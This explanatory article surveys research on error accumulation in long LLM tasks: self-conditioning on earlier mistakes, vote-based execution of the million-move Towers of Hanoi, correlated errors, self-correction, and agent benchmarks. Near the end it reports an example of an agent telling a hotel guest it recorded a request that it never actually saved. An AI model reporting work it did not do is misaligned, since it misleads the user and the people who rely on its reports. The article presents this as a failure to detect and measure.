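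| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Total after the slip | Update in this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | right |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | wrong |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | right |

Turn accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the previous total. Turn 3 therefore counts as correct, since 67 − 64 is 3. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, so this run fails at turn 2 and can't recover.

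### Larger models last longer

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time.

Larger models then kept a correct total for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, its turn accuracy averaged about 95.5% at best over those turns, so it must have done much worse on later turns than on the first.

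The models could look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did each task separately and had no running total to keep. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Formatting mistakes played a small part, except with Qwen3-8B, which often wrote the whole addition inside the tags meant for the result.

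In a later experiment, Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without writing out its working. At each step the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and flag any record it had already processed. The counter was right in all 8,000 steps of the basic test. Errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later duplicates repeated much older records. A model can therefore have several per-step error rates in one run, and only some of them may rise.

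### Planting errors in the history

In the running-sum task, turn accuracy fell as runs went on. The two possible causes are the growing length of the context and self-conditioning, the effect of the model's own earlier errors.

To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, length can't explain the extra drop, because the history is equally long each time.

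They found both effects. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, and it fell further as they planted more errors. Larger models largely avoided the first problem. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

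The researchers connect this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. If the history is full of wrong answers, the next answer is more likely to be wrong too, and the same holds for correct answers. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which could explain why size did not help.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same two effects in long written answers. Changing the share of earlier text that was correct changed the accuracy of what followed, and accuracy fell as the text grew longer, even when the share of earlier errors stayed the same.

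A planted error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval added 10 to the ledger's counter once, partway through each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and never corrected it, so every later update was right as measured by turn accuracy. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

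### Why reasoning models behaved differently

Sinha and colleagues then tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success on the task and so may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each new turn more independent of the previous ones. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

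Asking a model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working still self-conditioned. This doesn't show that training explains the difference, because the Gemma3 models stopped writing out their working unless their earlier working stayed in the context. The comparison therefore changed both the training and what stayed in the context.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more directly in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks, starting both versions from the same situations. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. Just after a planted error, those figures rose to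 67.3% and 65.7%. From these error states, the trained version won FrozenLake 51.3% of the time and the original 38.6%.

Training therefore improved recovery without improving the average step. Training aimed at recovery can have a larger effect. *PivotOPD* (2026) describes a method that teaches agents what to do in the turns after a serious mistake. Across 72 such mistakes, the trained agent recovered about nine times as often as its base model.

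Errors in their context can still make reasoning models less accurate. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Across eight kinds of task, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 21 difficult problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 59% to 21%. GPT-5 dropped from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%.

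Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, new attempts still resembled the wrong draft. This test is harder than the running sum because a wrong draft contains a complete but faulty solution to the same problem, while an old total only records an earlier addition. The finding that thinking fixes self-conditioning therefore holds for the running sum but not for every task, though the remaining effect was small for the strongest models.

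### Shortening or correcting the history

If old errors cause new ones, removing them from the context should help even without further training. Sinha and colleagues tried this with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns. Gemma3-12B maintained good accuracy for longer with shorter windows. The method suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

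Asking models to recheck the previous total before each turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context because the checks were so long. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

A more general remedy is to replace the history with a summary of the current state. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three older models on 100-turn conversations that required tracking things such as a budget or warehouse stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions got no harder. The replies stayed largely coherent, so a user would have had little warning. When a program supplied a correct summary of the state instead, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary also shortened the context and removed the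 model's earlier replies, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

Extra context can do harm even when it is meant to help. In Serval's ledger, starting each step with a list of the codes already seen reduced errors in spotting duplicates but made the counter fail in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text also made it fail every time.

Deleting a model's earlier reasoning is not always safe either. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. The model could do this when the software kept its earlier reasoning in the context, but its success rate collapsed without it. The model relied on that reasoning to keep its place in the procedure, whereas in the running-sum task the visible answers contained everything needed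 to continue.

These experiments contradict the assumption in LeCun's formula that the error rate is fixed. In the running-sum task, the rate rose as a run went on, and both training and context management changed it. METR's finding of a falling hazard rate, by contrast, comes from comparing separate tasks.

### Thousands of steps in a single reply

So far the models had handled one word per turn. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out its working, even DeepSeek-V3 could not add up four words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add up more than 100.

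The table gives their results for the leading models of 2025. The last column shows each result converted into an error rate per step with the horizon formula.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Even among models of the same period, there was an eighteenfold gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same arithmetic. If all language models share a minimum error rate, it must be below about one in 10,000 for this kind of step.

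The researchers acknowledge that the test has a weakness, because a model can in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, without working through it in order. They therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is believed to require more sequential work. Without written working, no model could multiply even two matrices. Thinking brought a large improvement, as it had with addition.

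### Errors that persist in agents' work

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read a published collection of failed agent runs annotated with what went wrong. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld (simulated household chores), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (research questions that require tools). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

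These percentages are rough, because judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks. Repetition also has other possible causes. An agent that lacks the skill to solve a problem may fail the same way each time, even when its history contains no errors.

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) tried to measure how much errors breed further errors when agents retry a task with the failed attempt still in their context. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, agents would have solved 98.6% of tasks within three tries if the attempts had been independent, but they solved 81.2%. Yang models this gap as the result of a per-step error rate 7.1 times higher after a failure. But a similar gap would also appear if some tasks were too hard for the agent, as in the customer-service results of Yao and colleagues, so the 7.1 estimate may be too high.

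In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) isolated the cause more carefully, though only in small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed tool call and its error message entered the context, the probability that the model would choose the same call from four options rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, and the wording of the error message mattered little. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition more common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

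Agents' mistakes also change things outside the context. In the running-sum task the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history corrects everything, but an agent that has saved a wrong booking must still change the booking. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped agents that had just saved a wrong entry in a planning task, edited the history, let one of the two models continue, and measured how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

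With the original history, the models got 50% of these entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, accuracy fell to 44%. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content. Both edits contained the correct value, but the false record also implied that nothing remained to be done. The edits differed in other ways too, such as the note appearing as a message from the user, so the difference in truthfulness may not explain the whole gap.

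In a second test, after an agent changed a database, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept the change or undid it, then told the next model that the change had succeeded or failed. When the change had been undone, a false report of success lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28%. When it had been kept, a true report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%. Software that shortens or tidies an agent's history therefore needs to check what happened before it removes a record of failure.

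### What the running sum leaves out

Task accuracy on the running sum counts a run as failed after its first mistake, even if the model later returns to the right total. Real agents often recover from their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, but in only 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Runs where they recovered from only some errors did no better, at 18.0%. Easier tasks may make both recovery and success more likely, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of recovery alone.

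The task also has only one correct path and very few kinds of action. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They describe self-conditioning as a property of the models they tested, not of the underlying architecture, and expect that further training could change it.

A calculator would remove every arithmetic error, and the researchers agree that tools can take over much of this work. But they point out that some reasoning is hard to turn into a program and that an agent must still call its tools correctly. Pai and Xian's experiment supports them. In their main test, ordinary software did all the arithmetic, and the model only had to make the calls in order and carry four numbers from one to the next. It produced the right hash in 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another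 71 runs, some of them abandoned development runs, gave no answer. In the runs with wrong answers, the tools computed everything correctly, but the model passed them a wrong number.

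## A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi: splitting a task and voting on each step

An agent can also guard against mistakes by attempting each step several times and voting on the result before continuing. The best-known demonstration uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks ordered by size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, moving only the top disk of a stack each time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

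### Apple's test and the dispute over it

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. They did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon reached zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

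A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes the failures to the length of the answer instead. It argues that the models understand the puzzle, since they can write a short program that solves it, but stop before finishing long lists of moves. The first version overestimated how much text the task required. The revised version acknowledges that most models collapsed well before reaching their output limits, and suggests that they stop because of perceived limits rather than actual ones.

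The pattern of errors doesn't fit this explanation well. A model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. Instead, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so it was not the main cause of failure there either.

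Sinha and colleagues blamed these failures on execution. Even a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse as disks are added. A model that solved the six-disk puzzle 90% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, solve the ten-disk puzzle about 18% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle about 0.1% of the time.

Slips over a long list of moves can't explain everything the Apple team found, although they are a better explanation for the Towers of Hanoi results than for the whole set of puzzles. In River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river without leaving certain pairs together, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on a version that takes only 11 moves, usually by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the model had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

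### One move at a time

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system, MAKER, had solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, and no program calculated the moves for it.

MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a simple strategy. Under this strategy, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which the software puts into the next prompt.

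Each call starts afresh, so the context stays short and contains none of the model's earlier reasoning, which is the usual source of self-conditioning. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. But if the system accepted a wrong position, that position would go into every later prompt, and the system would have no way to detect it.

To prevent this, MAKER requests the same move several times and accepts an answer only when it has k more votes than any other. Before counting votes, it also discards suspicious replies, meaning those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. The long replies often came from a model whose reasoning had become confused and repetitive. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those over roughly 700 tokens.

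### How voting reduces the error rate

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k votes ahead and contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k votes, and its probability is p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k).

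The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of w. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image that it loses, so its overall odds of winning are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. Written as a probability,

P(step is right) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p at 0.99 and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which is still slightly too often for a million-step task. The table shows the expected number of wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle and the chance of finishing with none.

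| Lead required (k) | Wrong moves if p = 0.99 | Chance of no errors | Wrong moves if p = 0.998 | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10,486 | almost zero | 2,097 | almost zero |
| 2 | 107 | almost zero | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% | 0.008 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.00002 | over 99.99% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99. A task 99 times as long therefore needs only one more vote of lead. To have at least a 95% chance of success at that accuracy, k must be 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million, 6 for a billion and 7 for a trillion. In general, for s steps and a small tolerated chance of failure d,

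k ≈ ln(s/d) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s · ln(s).

The cost grows this slowly only if the steps are small. A call that must produce 1,000 moves, each right 99% of the time, will almost never get them all right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving the 20-disk puzzle 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as solving it one move at a time.

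### The model, the cost and the result

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a random sample of moves. They then calculated the voting lead each model would need for a 95% chance of success, and what the run would cost at October 2025 prices.

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
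| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |

The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but the service hosting it was less dependable. Without voting, gpt-4.1-mini would get about 2,300 of the million moves wrong. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the formula gives a 99% chance of getting every move right, with an average of just over three valid votes per move.

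The run went almost exactly as the formula predicted. The one notable exception was move 10,241, which took 18 votes. In the two wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model had misread a peg's list of disks and taken the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one, so it treated putting disk 13 there as a legal move. Both replies chose the same wrong move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different answers. The right answer eventually pulled ahead.

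The result is evidence that a model with a per-step error rate of 0.2% can still complete long tasks, since voting kept the model's errors out of the solution.

### Conditions that made the vote work

The prompt supplied the plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out instructions reliably, not whether it could find a solution. They add that models asked for a strategy most often suggest this same one. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, also described the achievement as executing a known plan and named planning as the next step.

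Replies were also easy to compare. Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so the software could count identical replies. Two good paragraphs of a report, or two working versions of a program, will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that would add another step that could go wrong.

Most importantly, the errors had to be nearly independent. Suppose a model is right 99.8% of the time, so that one attempt at each of the million moves would produce about 2,100 errors. Now suppose 1% of those errors are shared, meaning the model makes the same mistake on that move every time. Voting could not correct those roughly 21 moves, and the chance of a perfect run would fall from 99% to less than one in a billion. For even a 50% chance, no more than about one error in 3,000 could be shared.

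A higher k doesn't help with such moves and can make errors more likely. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a move 60% of the time and the right answer the other 40%, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time when the required lead is three, and less than 2% of the time when it is ten.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move went wrong both times. But this check was too small to be reassuring. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would contain about 22 errors, and if 1% of them were shared, two runs would reveal a shared error only about a fifth of the time.

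The full run was a much better test, and some of its errors were shared. If all errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. When long replies were allowed and faulty formats were repaired, both votes were wrong far more often. Discarding these suspicious replies made such double errors less common, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

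### When the voters share mistakes

Outside this puzzle, shared errors are common. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a simple formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) includes a short proof that adding voters can't remove the uncertainty from a lasting correlation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a statistical model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks.

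One remedy is to make the voters differ, and Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between votes or using several models. But in the mathematics competition, telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards, did not improve results as much as hoped.

Voting among different models can also fail, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%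 of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Multiple-choice tests somewhat exaggerate this agreement because they offer only a few wrong options.

Sinha and colleagues had already tested voting on their running-sum task. At each turn, they had Gemma3-12B give many short answers without written working and took the most common one. Together, these answers used as many tokens as one answer with written working. Voting improved accuracy only slightly and was still less accurate than the single worked answer.

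Voting strengthens the answer that is already most common, so it can't supply a calculation the model can't do in one go. All the votes in a turn also started from the same history, including any wrong totals, which probably made their errors more alike. MAKER instead combined voting with step-by-step working. Each voter wrote out about 540 tokens of working for each move and started from a short prompt with the correct position.

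Longer outputs make agreement even harder. If each step is right 99% of the time, two independent attempts at a 100-step answer will both be right only 13% of the time. The wrong attempts will contain many different errors, so a vote on whole answers may not produce a clear winner.

### A puzzle with hard moves

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) next tested the method on Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, in which a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces must swap places by sliding or jumping forward. The researchers again supplied the strategy. With one move per call and a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and never with 13, although the puzzle with 13 a side takes only 195 moves.

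The errors were concentrated in a few moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any single move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got some moves wrong more than half the time. Typically it chose the right move but left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake on larger boards, but tended to add a piece. With 17 pieces a side, 17 separate replies agreed on the same wrong answer so often that the researchers raised the number of replies to 70 to expose the disagreement.

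A method called LEAD gives the model slightly more context on difficult moves. If the first votes all agree, the software accepts the move. If not, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made, then counts the rest as votes on the current move. This helps because a move that is hard from one starting point may be easy from another. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

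With LEAD, o4-mini solved 100% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 56% with 12 and 76% with 13. On the 13-piece puzzles, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves differed from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't appear to be intrinsic to the puzzle. They suspect that numbering the pieces would prevent many of the errors, but did not test this.

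### Tasks without a supplied plan

Attempts to do without a supplied plan are still on a much smaller scale. In a 2025 paper, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini work out how to split up the multiplication of two large numbers. Some calls proposed ways to divide the problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on each half before combining the results. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, there are well-known ways to split up multiplication, and the system stopped dividing after a fixed number of levels. The researchers list tasks of unknown length, and steps where good answers don't match exactly, as unsolved problems.

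An experiment from October 2026, reported in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, shows where splitting a task may stop helping. In four of its five tasks, ordinary software took over much of the work, such as choosing an operation and extracting its arguments. Small models running on a local computer then did about as well on those four as much larger ones, with a few exceptions. The fifth task, choosing a suitable name for an unlabelled shape from its description, could not be broken into simpler steps. The small models scored between 67% and 89% on it, and only the strongest models overall, Claude Opus and Claude Fable, reached 100%.

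## Checking by the model itself and by outside tools

Voting exposes an error only if other attempts disagree with it. A developer can instead have each answer checked by the model itself, a second model, or ordinary software that compares the work with a database or a set of formal rules. Whether this helps depends on how many errors the checker fixes and how many correct answers it makes wrong.

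### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Let e be the error rate before the check, f the share of wrong answers that the checker fixes, and s the share of correct answers that it turns into wrong ones. The error rate after the check is

e(1 − f) + (1 − e)s.

The first term counts the errors the checker missed and the second counts the new ones it made. The table applies the formula to four invented cases. The last column converts the error rates into 50% horizons, measured in steps.

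| Error rate before | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Error rate after | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 4% | 11.2% | from 3 steps to 6 |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 5.8% | from 14 steps to 12 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.6% | from 14 steps to 116 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.11% | from 693 steps to 630 |

The checker in the first two rows nearly halves the errors of a weak model but adds errors to the work of a better one. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 correct answers to spoil for every wrong one to fix. A check therefore helps only if f/s is greater than (1 − e)/e, which is 19 at that error rate and 999 at 0.1%. As models improve, a checker has to spoil a smaller share of correct answers to avoid adding more errors than it removes.

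Repeating a check doesn't make up for poor accuracy. If f and s stay the same in every round, the error rate settles at s/(s + f), whatever it was at the start. This final rate is 6.25% for the checker in the first two rows and 0.11% for the checker in the last two rows. In practice, later rounds will probably fix fewer errors because the easy ones have already been fixed.

### Self-review in the models of 2023

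The simplest way to check a model's answer is to have the same model review it. By 2023, several research teams had reported large gains from this method. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments after removing the procedure's access to information about which answers were right.

In the test, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer and noted any problems, then answered again with that feedback available. It did up to two rounds of review on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

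| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Huang and colleagues found that no model did better after reviewing its work. GPT-4 got only nine of 200 maths problems wrong at first, so its review could correct at most nine answers and could spoil any of the other 191. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none improved on the first answers' scores. A debate among copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than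 a simple vote over the same number of replies.

The earlier gains had depended on knowing the right answer. In those experiments the review stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one, and s in the formula was zero by design. When Huang and colleagues restored this rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question in that test has five options, and learning that an answer is wrong rules one out. Replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the remaining options, with up to two guesses per question, would have raised the score to about 88%.

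### Errors that models can fix but leave alone

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question, such as the sum of 1 and 1, and the wrong answer 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer appears as the start of the model's own reply. Everything else is identical, so a model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

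Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

Tsui measured how much less often models reach the right answer after their own error than after a user's. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. A model with a blind spot of 65% might reach the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Two commercial models also had blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

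Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after its own error in 4.5% of cases. This rose to 79.3% with "Wait" added and to 89.4% with thinking on.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. These are mostly polished answers, and the typical example in several popular collections contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a change of mind. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors,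 so it seems to have learned a general habit rather than new facts.

Planted errors may be easier to fix than a model's own, since they can be mistakes the model would rarely make, such as answering 3 to 1 + 1. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this range as a minimum for the share of its own errors a model could have caught. At those rates, a model that used its existing knowledge perfectly would lower a 5% error rate to between 4.5% and 4.8%, and spoiling one correct answer in 150 would cancel the gain. The benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to spoil a correct answer, because every item in it contains an error.

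### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method in which a model is trained on its own first and second attempts at a problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model's accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points from the first attempt to the second. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model. There was a larger drop in how often it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, from 15.8% of problems for the original model to 1.4% for the trained one.

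We can use the formula to estimate how far these results would carry over to a stronger model. The figures suggest that about 60% of the first attempts were right, so the trained model spoiled about 2.3% of its correct answers. If it fixed wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at the same rates on easier problems, self-review would lower accuracy once the error rate fell below about 14%.

The model also needed practice on its own mistakes, as with DAgger in imitation learning. Training it on ready-made pairs of wrong and right answers worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing faulty programs that someone else supplied, but made it worse at improving its own programs.

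Reasoning models make most of their corrections while reasoning, before they give an answer. Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot for their own errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did slightly better on two of the three sets of problems when the error was its own. Reasoning models can still do poorly when asked to check earlier work, as Sinha and colleagues found with the running sum and Cheng and colleagues found with wrong drafts.

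### Finished work that left the wrong records

The evidence of an agent's mistake is often in a file or a database rather than in the text it writes. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

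ThinkingBox is a test environment for such cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models on 507 invented tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent gets tools and the company's written policy, and talks to a simulated customer who reveals details only when asked. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter, but a missing change, a wrong value or an extra change means failure. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting from fresh records each time.

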